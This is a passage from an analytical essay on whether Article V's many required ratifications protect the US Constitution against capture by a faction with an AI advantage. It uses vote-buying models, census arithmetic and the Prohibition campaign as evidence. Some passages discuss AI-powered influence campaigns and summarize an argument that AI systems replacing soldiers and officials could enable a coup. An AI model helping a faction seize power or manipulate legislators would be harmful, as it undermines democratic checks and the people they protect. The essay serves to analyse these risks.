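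Blocs of states can matter more than the average correlation between states' votes. A faction that firmly controls 25 states needs only 13 of the other 25. If each of those has an independent 50% chance of ratifying, the faction has a 50% chance of success. If it controls 30 states, its chance rises to 87%. But 13 states beyond the faction's reach can block an amendment even if the other 37 always vote together. Assessing how well Article V protects against capture therefore means looking for 13 states that would resist the same pressure for different reasons.

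### What one more legislature costs

The estimate that buying ratification under Article V would cost about 15 times the opponents' budget assumes that the faction pays separately in every chamber. *Bargaining in Bicameral Legislatures* (Ansolabehere, Snyder and Ting, 2002) gives a reason to doubt this even without AI. Members of two chambers often answer to the same voters, so money that wins support in one can win it in the other.

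A hypothetical country has three equal states, each with three House districts and one senator. A senator supports a spending bill if it benefits at least two of the state's three districts. To win the House, a proposer needs to benefit five of the nine districts. If the proposer picks two districts in each of two states, plus any fifth district, the bill wins a House majority and two of the three senators. Winning the Senate therefore doesn't require benefiting any more districts than winning the House alone.

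Ansolabehere and colleagues prove a general version of this result for simple majority rule, where House districts fit inside Senate districts and the Senate can't amend the bill. If the Senate requires a larger majority, a second chamber can raise the cost. They also examined money bills in Congress from 1989 to 2000 and found that votes in the two chambers were linked but far from identical. When most of a state's House members supported a bill, its senators voted for it 90% of the time. When most opposed it, the senators still voted for it 64% of the time. The argument is about dividing money, and most constitutional amendments don't deliver benefits district by district. But it still suggests that the 75 or 76 chambers behind 38 ratifications may be closer to 38 separate obstacles, especially in states where one chamber's districts fit inside the other's.

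On this view, AI extends this saving from two chambers to all of them. A campaign has a fixed cost F, which covers work such as developing the arguments and building the systems, and a further cost c for each legislature, so a campaign in n legislatures costs F + nc. Requiring one more legislature protects against capture by adding c to that total. If AI shrinks c towards zero, the number of legislatures has almost no effect on the campaign's budget.

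Suppose the fixed cost F is $10 million and the cost per legislature c is $1 million. Winning 10 legislatures costs $20 million and winning 38 costs $48 million. If AI cuts c to $50,000, the totals are $10.5 million and $11.9 million, so winning the other 28 legislatures adds only 13%. The fixed cost might also rise, if capture requires the best AI. Then wealth or access to that AI would decide who can attempt capture, and the number of legislatures would hardly matter.

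Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, estimated such costs for online propaganda, mostly from reports on Russian operations. A post written by a person cost about 44 cents in wages, and one written by a model with no human check cost about 1 cent. At those prices, an operator who spent $100,000 getting a model to work would recover the money after about 233,000 posts. If people reviewed the model's drafts, the saving could reach 70%.

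The essayists Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier wrote early on that lobbyists, who tend to concentrate on Congress or a single state, could use AI to "more easily infiltrate a large number of state-level" lawmaking bodies (quoted in The Washington Times, 2023). They were mainly worried about microlegislation, small changes to bills that serve a narrow interest. In an extract in the Berkman Klein Center's *How AI Could Write Our Laws* (2023), they warn that such changes can make it hard to tell who benefits. Microlegislation is less of a danger in ratification, because every state votes on the same public text and can't alter it.

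A campaign also pays for more than writing. Musser points out that propagandists need networks of accounts and ways to reach an audience, which may cost more than the posts. If written material made up 30% of the cost in each state, making it free would lower c from $1 million to $700,000, and 38 legislatures would still cost about $37 million. The single-target view holds only if AI also takes over most of the local work. That work includes knowing which committee chair owes whom a favour, or which farmers' group a senator listens to. Much of this isn't in any public record, and a legislator may tell it only to someone they have known for years. A faction can hire people who know these things, but it has to do so separately in each state.

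The faction's opponents can use AI too. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that campaigns were already experimenting with AI text messages to hear from voters and sometimes to persuade them. If AI makes influence equally cheap for both sides, the ratio between their budgets stays the same, and so does the protection that the vote-buying models predict.

A rival can also change what a faction tries to do. Kunievsky (2025), in *Polarization by Design*, models a ruling elite that needs majority support and can pay to shift public opinion. An elite with no rival gains from keeping the public almost evenly divided, because it can then tip the majority cheaply whenever it wants a different policy. If two opposed elites alternate in power, the other side can tip an evenly divided public just as easily, so each has a reason to push opinion to a point where its rival can't easily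 move it back. But the model gives both elites the same tools, while a faction with an AI advantage by definition has better ones. Opponents' own AI reduces that advantage without removing it.

The links between legislatures can also work against the faction. Suppose it uses a trick that would outrage legislators, such as sending thousands of letters from invented constituents. If each state has an independent 5% chance of exposing the trick, and news of it would end the campaign everywhere, a campaign in 10 states escapes exposure 60% of the time, but one in 38 states escapes only 14% of the time. In this case each added state protects the constitution, as under unanimity, because the faction has to avoid exposure in all of them. This protection works only against methods that depend on secrecy. If the faction openly makes a better case than anyone else can, there is nothing to expose, and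 a warning from one state gives the others no reason to refuse.

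## The view that more required consents mainly help those who block or bypass change

A required consent protects whatever rule is in force, however the rule came about. The earlier scale for dismissing judges runs from 0 (nobody can) to 10 (the president can at will). Suppose the two chambers want 1 and 3, the assembly of the states wants 8, and a court reinterprets the constitution in a way that moves the rule from 2 to 7. The two chambers alone could undo this, because both prefer anything below 7. If the assembly must also agree, the president keeps the new power, because the assembly rejects anything below 7.

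On the blocking view, a faction can gain a great deal of power through ordinary laws, contracts or control of a technology, none of which needs ratification. For example, a company could come to run most of a government's computing under ordinary contracts without needing the consent of any state legislature. Once a faction holds such power, it only has to block the amendment that would restrain it. In the United States, 34 senators, 146 representatives or one legislative chamber in each of 13 states can do that.

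By the vote-buying estimate for Article V, the faction's opponents then have to outspend it about 21 to one if it can respond last in every chamber. Each added consent therefore raises the price of capture by amendment, but also the price of using an amendment to undo a capture achieved in any other way.

### An amendment rule that nobody can use

In *Let's fix how we fix the Constitution*, the legal scholar Sanford Levinson (2022) chose Article V when asked to name one defect in the US Constitution. He calls it an "iron cage" because he can hardly imagine a controversial amendment getting through it. He also blames Americans' veneration of the text, and thinks they have come to assume that if they can't fix the Constitution in practice, it isn't really broken.

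Albert (2022), in *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?*, explains Levinson's distinction between two kinds of clause. Courts can reinterpret open phrases such as "due process", but only an amendment can change what Levinson calls the hard-wired parts, such as the two senators for every state, because nobody can reasonably dispute what those clauses mean.

Albert calls the American condition constructive unamendability, meaning that the text allows amendment but politics makes it impossible. Germany's protected clauses and India's basic structure doctrine, by contrast, are legal bars to amendment. *The Constructive Unamendability of the U.S. Constitution* (Albert 2023) lists five causes: the many veto points of a federation, party polarization, veneration of the text, long disuse of Article V, and the habit of taking constitutional disputes to court.

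Only the first of these is about the number of bodies. Albert points out that about a century ago, under the same Article V, the country ratified four amendments in less than a decade. Some members of Congress at the time thought amendment had become too easy and proposed to make it harder. So the number of required consents can't by itself explain the present deadlock, which Albert expects to end eventually, though he doesn't say when.

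Some evidence suggests that rigid constitutions are fragile. Huq (2014), in *The Function of Article V*, reports a study by Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton of about 935 constitutional systems between 1789 and 2006. They found that rigid constitutions don't last as long as flexible ones, although the very easiest to amend are also fragile. The US Constitution scores 0.04 on their flexibility scale of 0 to 1, so its long survival is a puzzle for them. But a rigid constitution can end without being captured, because a country may replace it with a better one.

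The historian Jill Lepore makes a stronger claim. The Arts Fuse's *Book Review* quotes her as writing that "when amendment becomes impossible, the risk of insurrection rises", and the reviewer connects this to the Civil War and to January 2021. The historical evidence is thin and mixed. No amendment passed between 1804 and 1865, a gap that ended in war, but none passed between 1870 and 1913 either, and that gap ended in the four amendments Albert mentions.

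### Changing the meaning and leaving the text alone

One way around ratification is to change what the constitution means in practice. In an interview on 99% Invisible's *Constitution Breakdown #8*, Lepore distinguishes "informal amendment", which happens gradually through habit, from "de facto amendment", in which a court decision changes how people understand a clause. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman goes further in his theory of higher lawmaking. He argues that Americans made changes as large as formal amendments during the New Deal of the 1930s, when a movement with deep popular support won repeated elections and the Supreme Court came to accept its programme. Pozen and Schmidt (2021), in *The Puzzles and Possibilities of Article V*, note that even Ackerman doesn't claim this added words to the constitution's text.

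Choosing judges requires far less than higher lawmaking in Ackerman's sense, which needs a mass movement. Lepore (2026), in *Constitution was made to be amended. So what's stopping us?*, writes that as polarization grew after 1968, members of Congress almost stopped proposing amendments, and advocates turned to influencing who sits on the Supreme Court and how the justices read the Constitution. Her main example is originalism, the theory that judges must follow the Constitution's original meaning. Originalists say they are restoring the Constitution, while Lepore regards their theory as a way of changing it.

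Ratifying an amendment takes the votes of about 3,250 members of Congress and state legislatures, while five of the nine Supreme Court justices can reinterpret a clause. The president and a majority of the Senate choose each justice, and Congress can add seats to the Court by ordinary law. A faction that held the presidency and both houses by narrow margins could therefore change the meaning of many clauses without any state's consent.

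The Supreme Court's decision of April 29, 2026 in Louisiana v. Callais is a recent example of how much a court can change without a vote by any legislature. The Court held that a majority-Black congressional district was unconstitutional. According to The Fulcrum's *After Callais*, a critical opinion piece, the ruling also made challenges under Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act harder to win and protected maps that serve a state's declared partisan goals.

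An amendment can reverse any such ruling, as Albert points out in The Fulcrum's *Constitution Day 2025*, and several have done so. The Sixteenth Amendment allowed the income tax after the Court had ruled against one. But if nobody can use Article V, a ruling on the Constitution stands until the Court changes course. The blocking view is most convincing here, because the amendment rule keeps the faction's opponents from reversing a ruling without keeping the faction from seeking one.

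### Disputes over what Article V requires

A faction might also claim to have followed Article V when it hasn't. Pozen and Schmidt list many questions the text leaves open, including whether ratification has a time limit, whether Congress can withdraw an amendment it has proposed, and whether courts or Congress decide if an amendment is valid. The legal scholar Charles Black thought the Constitution plainly required the president's approval, which 26 of the 27 amendments lack. Most amendments faced credible legal objections when they were adopted. Pozen and Schmidt argue that they succeeded mainly because officials and the public accepted them.

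They make the general point with an imaginary country, Sovereignia, whose amendment rule is as precise as lawyers can make it. The rule can't ensure that its people will keep obeying it. They might one day accept an amendment that breaks the rule or reject one that complies with it.

Pozen and Schmidt propose that where Article V is unclear, interpreters should prefer the reading that makes amendment easier. They also think Congress is the best body to settle whether a disputed amendment is valid. These proposals would help reformers break the deadlock, but they would equally help a faction that controlled Congress and was a few states short of the required 38, since its own members would judge whether the doubtful ratifications counted.

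### Taking power without anyone's consent

The Constitution began by bypassing an amendment rule. The Articles of Confederation required all thirteen states to agree, but the Philadelphia convention provided that its new text would take effect once nine had ratified it. The unanimity rule did not stop the delegates because they had enough support to ignore it. However, they still sought the approval of elected conventions, which a faction seizing power by force would not do.

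Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that AI could make it easier to seize power. A coup now needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the government running, and they can stop it if enough of them refuse. If AI systems could do this work, a small group that controlled them would no longer need those people.

If this argument is right, AI would remove the need for soldiers and officials to consent, an informal requirement that no constitution lists but every coup plotter has had to meet. Requiring more legislatures to ratify amendments would not replace it. The argument concerns AI systems that could take over most military and administrative work, so it depends on how much of that work governments hand over and who controls the systems.

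### What easier amendment would and would not solve

*Fixing Article V*, a chapter in a collection from the magazine Liberal Currents, is one of several recent proposals to loosen Article V. It objects less to the difficulty of amendment than to the equal weight given to every state, which lets a small part of the population block a change. It suggests a national referendum or a count of states weighted by population. It also defends the legal scholar Akhil Amar's idea that the people may amend the Constitution outside Article V. It concedes that there is no agreed way to tell a valid amendment of that kind from an invalid one, and a faction could exploit that lack of agreement.

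Russ Feingold, a former US senator, and Peter Prindiville set out a more cautious plan in The Progressive. Voters would ratify amendments, which would need a majority nationally and in enough states. Congress could propose amendments by a smaller majority, perhaps with a second vote in the next Congress as a safeguard. The plan builds on Senator Robert La Follette's 1913 proposal, which was close to the rule that Switzerland and Australia use.

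In *Springboard to Article V*, Codrington (2025) works within the existing federal amendment rule. He wants reformers to amend state constitutions first, so that the state campaigns produce tested texts and organizations for a later federal amendment. He admits that state constitutional change can also take rights away, as in the Jim Crow era, when Southern states used their constitutions to keep Black citizens from voting.

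Any of these changes could also help a faction attempting capture. Suppose Article V required only simple majorities in Congress and ratification by 26 states. In the vote-buying model, buying Congress would cost a faction about 4 times its opponents' budget instead of 6, and buying the states would cost about 8 times that budget instead of 15. The total would fall from about 21 times the opponents' budget to about 12. The same reductions would apply to opponents who proposed an amendment to restrain the faction. Which effect matters more depends on whether the faction still needs to change the constitution's text.

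Experience with easy amendment gives some reason for caution. California voters can amend the state constitution by petition and ballot. Feingold and Prindiville acknowledge that the state designed this system to check special interests, but that those interests now often pay for the proposals. The Liberal Currents chapter mentions that Recep Tayyip Erdoğan used referendums to remove constitutional obstacles to his rule in Turkey. A faction with much better AI would probably find a single national vote an attractive target.

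Huq defends rigidity on different grounds. He suggests, without claiming to prove it, that early Americans had reason to build national parties and a national bank only if their rivals couldn't threaten to rewrite the Constitution and demand a larger share of the benefits. If he is right, the Constitution's rigidity helped create organizations outside government that any faction later seeking control would have to overcome.

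### Restraining a faction without an amendment

A faction may not need an amendment, and its opponents may not need one either. *The Shrinking Constitution of Settlement* (2019) summarizes a reply to Levinson by the legal scholar Jack Balkin, who thinks ordinary laws and agreements between states can remedy the Constitution's worst defects. Legislators could use the same means against a faction with an AI advantage, for example by limiting what the government may buy from one company or requiring outside control of military AI.

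This reply is weaker if the faction holds the presidency. Congress would then need two-thirds of each house to override a veto, the same majority it needs to propose an amendment. An ordinary law still doesn't need ratification by 38 states, but a later majority can repeal it, and judges the faction chose can strike it down.

Balkin also argues that the Constitution's fixed features limit the lasting damage a president can do. The Constitution sets a president's term at four years, and no court can plausibly read that as eight. A faction that wants a longer term must either win an amendment or break a rule that everybody understands. An open breach gives soldiers, officials and voters a common reason to refuse to cooperate at the same moment. Gradual reinterpretation or a dispute over one of Article V's unclear points gives them no such moment. The protection also depends on the faction still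 needing the cooperation of people who can refuse it.

### The facts on which the three views part

- **How much the legislatures' decisions are linked.** The added-cost view assumes that enough states would resist a captor independently, and the single-target view doubts it.
- **What one more legislature costs a campaign.** Past campaigns that won dozens of legislatures can show how much local work each one took, even without AI.
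- **Whether AI changes that cost, and for whom.** A lasting advantage for one side would matter more than cheaper influence for both.
- **Whom demanding rules stop in practice.** The blocking view predicts that they mostly defeat changes with broad support, as critics say of Canada's deadlock, and seldom defeat an attempt at capture.
- **Who decides when a consent is late, withdrawn or otherwise in doubt.** If a faction can control that decision, it may need fewer genuine ratifications than the rule requires.
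- **What a faction does when it can't get an amendment.** If courts, decrees or force give it nearly the same power, further consents protect only the text. If those routes are slower, weaker or easier to resist, blocking the amendment is worth a good deal.

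## How small a share of the population can ratify or block a US amendment

Article V gives each state equal weight, regardless of population. Wyoming, with 589,000 residents, counts as much toward ratification as California, with 39.4 million. The share of Americans living in ratifying states therefore depends on which states ratify, and census data are enough to calculate the smallest and largest possible shares.

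### The arithmetic by state

The newest estimates, for July 2025, belong to the U.S. Census Bureau's *State Population Totals and Components of Change* (2026), and AGC, a construction trade association, reprints the full table. The fifty states had 341,091,212 people. (The 693,645 people of the District of Columbia have no say in ratification, so the shares below leave them out.)

The 38 least populous states, from Wyoming up to Washington State, have 137,825,132 people, or 40.4% of the total. If they all ratify an amendment, it becomes law. The other twelve states, with 59.6% of the people, can't stop it because blocking takes thirteen states.

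The 13 least populous states, from Wyoming up to Nebraska, have 15,071,494 people, or 4.4% of the population. If they all refuse to ratify an amendment, it fails, even if everyone in the other 37 states wants it. The 34 least populous states, which could together make Congress call an amendment convention, have 107,731,134 people, or 31.6%. In April 2020, by the Census Bureau's figures, the 13 least populous states had 4.4% of the population, the 34 least populous had 31.7%, and the 38 least populous, enough to ratify an amendment, had 40.4%. Five years of fast growth in Texas and Florida barely changed these shares.

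The 40% figure covers only ratification, the last stage of an amendment. The 38 smallest states have 76 of the 100 senators, more than the two-thirds needed to pass a proposal in the Senate, but only 178 of the 435 representatives, because House seats follow population. They would need another 112 representatives from the large states to reach two-thirds in the House. Without those votes, they could get a proposal only through a convention.

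### How the shares have changed

The philosopher Peter Suber calculated the smallest shares of the population that could ratify or block an amendment at every census from 1790 to 1980. His *Population Changes and Constitutional Amendments* (1987) explains that when the framers wrote Article V, any three-fourths of the states contained a large majority of the people. A minority could first ratify an amendment in 1820, when the smallest three-fourths of the states held 49.6% of the population. A minority could still do so in 1830 but not in 1840, and has been able to since 1850. The share stayed between 46% and 49% until the twentieth century, then fell to 39.8% by 1970. It rose to 41.1% in 1980, according to Suber's table *Relative Strength of Voice of Citizens of the Various States*.

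The share that can block was 13.3% in 1790. It hasn't reached 10% since 1820, and by 1980 it was down to 4.3%.

Both shares fell because state populations became more unequal. Virginia had nearly 12 times as many people as Delaware in 1790. California had almost 60 times as many as Alaska in 1980, and it now has 67 times as many as Wyoming.

Suber did these sums with a pencil and a hand calculator. In *Second Thoughts on Population Changes and Constitutional Amendments*, he warns that the appendices probably contain errors and asks somebody to check them by computer. One of his footnotes gives a quarter of 52 as 14 instead of 13. The 2025 shares are close to his for 1980, which supports his figures for that year but is little evidence that those for older censuses are right.

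The history fits poorly with the simplest version of the added-cost view. Between 1790 and today, the number of states needed to ratify an amendment rose from about ten to 38, while the smallest share of the population those states could contain fell from a clear majority to two-fifths. A campaign must now win many more legislatures, but they may represent a smaller part of the country.

### What has happened in practice

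No amendment has become law with the support of states containing less than half the population. Suber's *The Possibility of Federalist Minority Amendment* lists the states that ratified each amendment after the Bill of Rights, in the order they ratified it. The states that made up the required three-fourths held 79.6% of the population on average, with a low of 62.5% for Prohibition. The average would be around 76% if a state's size had no effect on whether it ratified early, so the successful amendments had slightly more support from large states than expected by chance.

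States with a small share of the population haven't blocked an amendment at the ratification stage either. Suber concludes that states with less than a quarter of the population did not cause any of the six defeats in the states. He found that the states that never ratified the Equal Rights Amendment held 28% to 30% of Americans and included Illinois, the largest of them, although he had begun his research sure that thinly populated rural states had killed the amendment.

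This record is weaker evidence about blocking than about ratifying. Any amendment that a minority pushed through would be in the Constitution, but the list of defeats omits any amendment that Congress never sent out because it expected thirteen small states to refuse.

### One level down, to the voters

The calculation so far counts everyone in a state as agreeing with its legislature. But a faction needs only a majority of a legislature's seats, and only a majority of the votes in each district it wins.

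Suppose a chamber has 100 districts with 1,000 voters each. A faction that wins 51 districts by 501 votes to 499, and gets no votes in the other 49, controls the chamber with 25,551 of the 100,000 votes, just over a quarter. If the other chamber's districts cover the same areas, the same voters can win both.

A quarter of the voters in states with 40.4% of the people, or about 10.1% of the country, could be enough to ratify an amendment. Blocking one requires half the seats in one chamber in each of the thirteen smallest states. Those states have 4.4% of the people, so a quarter of their voters, or about 1.1% of the country, is enough.

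These floors assume that districts within a state have equal populations, turnout is the same everywhere, and each race has two candidates. They also assume that every seat in the chamber is open at once, although many state senates elect only half their members at a time. A third candidate could lower the floors, since somebody could then win a district with 34% of the vote. Low turnout in the districts the faction wins could also lower them. But to reach the floors, the faction's voters would have to live in exactly the right places and never waste a vote, which no real party manages.

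The 10% floor also leaves out Congress. Winning 290 House districts by bare majorities takes about a third of the country's voters, and those same voters could also elect the senators and state legislators the faction needs. The lowest share for an amendment that goes through Congress is therefore about 33%. The share could be as low as 10% only if a convention proposed the amendment, and nobody knows how such a convention would vote.

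### Counting the legislators

People have worried for more than a century about how few politicians it takes to amend the Constitution. Suber collects some early estimates in a footnote. In 1919 Senator Ashurst of Arizona told the Senate that 4,500 men could "Prussianize the Republic." In 1929 the lawyer Finis Garrett put the minimum at about 4,000, and in 1930 Selden Bacon put the number of state legislators needed at 1,300.

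As few as 183 people could block an amendment, based on the chamber sizes in NCSL's *2025 State & Legislative Partisan Composition* (2025). They would make up half the members, rounded up where the number is odd, of each of thirteen state senates. Alaska's senate has 20 members, Delaware's and Nevada's have 21 each, New Hampshire's has 24, Hawaii's has 25 and Utah's has 29. Arizona, Oregon and Vermont have 30 senators each, Texas and Wyoming have 31, and Ohio and Tennessee have 33.

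This count assumes that everyone attends and that a tied vote defeats the amendment. If somebody outside the chamber can break a tie in favour of ratification, the blockers need a majority in the five senates with an even number of seats, and the total rises to 188. The law on such ties is unsettled. The Kansas Senate split 20 to 20 on the Child Labor Amendment in 1937, and the lieutenant governor cast the deciding vote to ratify. In *Coleman v. Miller* (1939), the US Supreme Court justices divided equally on whether courts could rule on that vote.

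Supermajority requirements make blocking easier. If all thirteen senates required three-fifths of their members to ratify, 153 senators could block an amendment. Where presiding officers decide what comes to a vote, thirteen of them could keep an amendment off the floor for as long as their own majorities let them.

Ratifying an amendment takes far more legislators than blocking one. In the 38 states where the fewest legislators are needed, bare majorities in both chambers (or in Nebraska's only chamber) total 2,430 people, about a third of all state legislators. If only a bare quorum attended each chamber and a majority of those present was enough, about half as many could ratify, which is close to Bacon's figure. Requiring three-fifths, or a majority of all members whether present or not, would raise that number.

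| | To ratify | To block |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest share of the people, if states act as units | 40.4% | 4.4% |
| Smallest share of voters, with bare majorities in equal districts | 10.1% | 1.1% |
| Fewest state legislators, with full attendance | 2,430 | 183 |

A small state can have more legislators to win over than a large one. Each of California's 40 senators represents about 984,000 people, while each of New Hampshire's 400 representatives represents about 3,500. Winning both chambers takes 62 legislators in California and 214 in New Hampshire, the most of any state. A faction that mainly persuades voters would therefore start with small states, while one that targets legislators directly might prefer California.

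### Whether the small states vote together

The 40% and 4% figures describe real coalitions only if small states have something in common that large states lack. Suber thought they did to some extent. He found that Black and Hispanic Americans, union members and people in poverty were concentrated in the large states, so these groups had lost more power over amendments than others. He expected small states to favour amendments that would permit school prayer or ban most abortions, but cautioned that they aren't simply conservative.

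Current party control supports his caution, because an issue that divides the parties would split the thirteen least populous states almost evenly. According to NPR's *Midterm voters ended the long-running GOP dominance in state legislatures* (2026), Democrats were likely to run 24 legislatures after the November elections and Republicans 22, with some votes still uncounted. Among those thirteen states, Republicans control the legislatures of Wyoming, the two Dakotas, Montana, West Virginia and Nebraska (whose legislature is officially nonpartisan). Democrats control those of Vermont, Delaware, Rhode Island, Maine, New Hampshire and Hawaii. In Alaska, members of both parties governed together in each chamber, according to a table by Stateside (2026), so neither party is in sole control.

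The table below gives the shares for coalitions that follow party lines instead. Neither party controls 38 legislatures, so the coalition in the last row also includes the four states that neither party controls (Alaska, Georgia, North Carolina and Texas) and enough of the other party's smallest states to reach 38.

| | Led by Republicans | Led by Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Legislatures the party controls | 22 | 24 |
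| Share of the people in those states | 30.8% | 53.1% |
| Share in the party's 13 smallest states, enough to block | 8.6% | 11.2% |
| Share in a 38-state coalition | 56.4% | 74.5% |

Both coalitions would represent a majority of Americans. Republicans could in theory assemble one with only 46.2% of the population if they left out Georgia, North Carolina and Texas and won over Alaska and the fifteen smallest Democratic states. But a party that could win Massachusetts and Maryland would be very unlikely to lose Texas. Any Democratic coalition that includes all the party's own states would represent at least 61.9% of the population.

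The US Senate also gives small states extra weight. Evans and Hoffman (2008) studied Senate votes in which the winning side represented a minority of the population. Such votes became more common when roll calls were close and when the majority party's senators represented a smaller share of the country. A minority can win a close Senate vote by a seat or two, but it is much less likely to win three-fourths of the states, because it would need the support of many legislatures that the other party controls.

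States with a minority of the US population could therefore ratify an amendment, but this is unlikely in current politics. They could easily block one, even in current politics, although a party relying on its own small states would need two or three times the minimum of 4.4% of the population.

### What the gap means for the three views

A faction that wants to rewrite the Constitution needs the votes of at least 2,430 state legislators, while 183 others in the right legislatures can block it. That gap is the best support in these figures for the view that requiring many ratifications makes capture harder.

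Proponents of the single-target view would reply that although 183 legislators could block an amendment, nothing guarantees that they would. At present, a faction working through one party would face at least 22 legislatures run by the other, well over the thirteen needed to block an amendment. A faction that could influence legislators in both parties, perhaps through AI systems they all used, would not face that obstacle. The population figures also matter more if AI makes it cheap to persuade voters. Winning a quarter of the voters in the 38 smallest states requires persuading about a fifth as many people as winning half the voters in the whole country.

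The gap most helps those who want to block an amendment. A faction that had already gained power through contracts or court rulings could protect it with the same 183 legislators, while its opponents would need the 2,430 to ratify an amendment against it. Suber had "a little crisis of conscience" about publishing his essay because it would show strategists for causes popular in small states how much power they had. A faction with an AI advantage would hardly need the essay, since the calculation takes a few minutes with a census table.

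Suber first proposed a national referendum as the remedy, but by 1999 he preferred to weight each state's vote by its population. He doubted that the small states would ever ratify such a change. Weighting would also let fewer legislators block an amendment, a drawback he doesn't discuss. If ratification required states with three-fourths of the population, states with a minority of the population could no longer ratify an amendment, and blocking one would take states with more than a quarter. California, Texas and Florida together have 27.7%, so their three legislatures could block every amendment. Half the members of each state's senate would be enough, a total of 56 people, which is fewer than a third of the number who can do it now.

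## Whether one campaign can win dozens of legislatures: Prohibition and the Twenty-Seventh Amendment

How hard it is to ratify an amendment depends on how hard legislators are to win over, as well as how many are needed. The best evidence on how hard they are to win over is the Eighteenth Amendment, which banned the manufacture, sale and transport of intoxicating liquor. The Anti-Saloon League, a private pressure group, campaigned for it, and 46 of the 48 state legislatures ratified it.

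### How the League used a minority of voters

The League began in Ohio in 1893. Daniel Okrent tells its story in *Wayne B. Wheeler*, a Smithsonian magazine profile of the lawyer who became its chief strategist. Older temperance groups had taken up many causes. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union also promoted government ownership of utilities and vegetarianism, and the Prohibition Party had policies on forests and the post office. The League wanted only to end the trade in alcohol. It ran no candidates, and according to Humanities' *Going Dry* (2011), it didn't care which party a politician belonged to or whether he drank. It backed anyone who voted for "dry" laws against alcohol and attacked anyone who didn't.

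The League's state branches worked with churches, according to Ohio State University's *Anti-Saloon League*, and tens of thousands of churches gave it money. Congregations already met every week and trusted their ministers, so the League didn't have to build a new following in each town.

Wheeler told the journalist Lincoln Steffens that he worked "the way the bosses do it, with minorities." Suppose a district has 10,000 voters, of whom 4,500 support one candidate, 4,900 support the other, and 600 vote as the League advises. The League's choice wins either way, by 5,100 to 4,900 if it backs the first candidate and by 5,500 to 4,500 if it backs the second. Neither candidate can risk offending the 600, even if most of the district drinks alcohol. In a referendum on alcohol, the same 600 people would be 6% of the vote and would probably lose.

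This works only where the bloc is larger than the margin between the candidates, and only if the other side has no bloc of its own. If another 600 voters had punished every dry candidate just as reliably, the two groups would have cancelled out. The "wets", who opposed Prohibition, had no comparable bloc. Davis (2008) adds in *Liquor Laws and Constitutional Conventions* that brewers and winemakers believed almost until the end that any ban would exempt their products.

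The League's first big test was Ohio, where it opposed 70 sitting legislators from both parties, nearly half the legislature, and all 70 lost. The legislature then passed a bill letting the voters of each locality decide whether to allow saloons. Governor Myron Herrick insisted on changes before signing it, so the League set out to remove him in 1905. Herrick had won in 1903 by the largest plurality in Ohio's history, and Republicans had lost only one race for governor in almost twenty years. The League held more than 300 rallies against him. On the Thursday before the election, by his own account, Wheeler got hold of a confidential letter in which the brewers' association asked its members to help Herrick quietly. He sent thousands of photographed copies to churches that Sunday. Herrick lost, though every other Republican on the statewide ticket won.

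Politicians in other states could read about this in the newspapers. The League probably didn't have to defeat 70 legislators in every state, because its reputation from one state frightened politicians in others.

### From dry towns to the Constitution

For its first twenty years, the League worked upwards from towns and counties to states. Poelmans and Taylor (2022), in *Adjusting the Lights*, count three states with statewide prohibition in 1906 and 33 by 1919. They say the League deliberately started where resistance was weakest, on the theory that a voter who supported a dry town might later support a dry county, then a dry state and finally a dry nation. Their statistical work only partly supports this theory. It suggests that laws allowing dry towns were more often a substitute for statewide bans than a step towards them, since opponents accepted these laws as a compromise.

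Two events in 1913 persuaded the League to seek a constitutional amendment. First, Congress overrode President Taft's veto of the Webb-Kenyon Act, which barred shipments of alcohol into dry states in violation of their laws. The House voted 246 to 95, well above the two-thirds required. Second, the federal government introduced an income tax, which the Sixteenth Amendment had just permitted. Until then, the strongest argument against a national ban was that the government needed the revenue from alcohol taxes. By Davis's figures, alcohol taxes supplied 32.2% of federal revenue in 1913, but by 1917 income taxes supplied 35%.

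The House first voted on a Prohibition amendment in December 1914, 197 to 190 in favor, far short of the two-thirds required. The Anti-Saloon League then turned to the elections of 1916. It had about 50,000 lecturers, fundraisers and vote counters, and in one year it spent the equivalent of more than $50 million in 2010 money. Its printing plant in Westerville, Ohio, employed 200 people and ran 24 hours a day, according to Westerville History Museum's *American Issue Publishing Company*. The museum's *Getting the Word Out* reports that the plant produced 40 tons of anti-alcohol literature a month.

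Congress approved the amendment in 1917, by 65 to 20 in the Senate and 282 to 128 in the House. Each majority was only eight votes more than the two-thirds required, though Okrent calls them gigantic. According to the Westerville History Museum, the wets had proposed a time limit for ratification, which they were sure would stop the amendment, and the drys agreed to seven years. Ratification took 394 days, ending on January 16, 1919, when Nebraska became the 36th state to ratify, with a vote of 96 to 0 in its lower house. Ten more states followed, and only Connecticut and Rhode Island held out.

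### Rural seats and Ohio's voters

Wheeler could accept the time limit because he was already in a hurry. The Washington Examiner's *Prohibition at 100* (2020) explains that he expected the 1920 census to shift power from the countryside to the cities. He warned that "forty new wet Congressmen will come from the great wet centers" (quoted by Ley and Clayton in *Constitutional Choices*), though Congress didn't redistribute its seats after that census. His haste fits a model by the legal scholars Boudreaux and Pritchard, in which a group's choice between an amendment and an ordinary law depends partly on how much opposition it expects. Unlike an ordinary law, an amendment would protect the ban from the new members he expected.

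The Anti-Saloon League's strength was mostly rural, and many state legislatures gave rural areas more seats than their populations justified. Ley and Clayton write that the drys saw their best chance in the 36 most rural states. The Prohibition amendment has the smallest population share in Suber's list. Davis quotes a 1932 complaint by the writer Joseph Pollard that outdated districts in Illinois had made it easy for the League to dictate its policy to wet Chicago. Dozens of legislatures had the same flaw, so a campaign that could exploit it in one state could exploit it in others, and their decisions were correlated even though no single party controlled them.

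Legislators' votes still partly reflected local opinion. The political scientists Olson and Snyder compared ratification votes in state lower houses with the results of local referendums on alcohol, in a study that one of them summarizes in Broadstreet's *Prohibition, Parties, and Representation*. Members from drier districts were more likely to vote to ratify, in the one-party South as well as in the North. But overall support for ratification was much higher than support for dry measures in Congress, and local opinion alone can't easily explain Nebraska's 96 to 0 vote.

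In 1918, Ohio's voters amended the state constitution to allow referendums on the ratification of federal amendments. The legislature ratified Prohibition in January 1919, and that November the voters rejected the ratification by fewer than 500 votes out of about a million. In *Hawke v. Smith* (1920), the US Supreme Court held unanimously that their vote had no effect. Article V gives the decision to "legislatures", which the Court read to mean a state's representative lawmaking body, not its electorate. The Court also reasoned that ratifying an amendment isn't an act of legislation, so a state can't require a popular vote on it as it can on its own laws.

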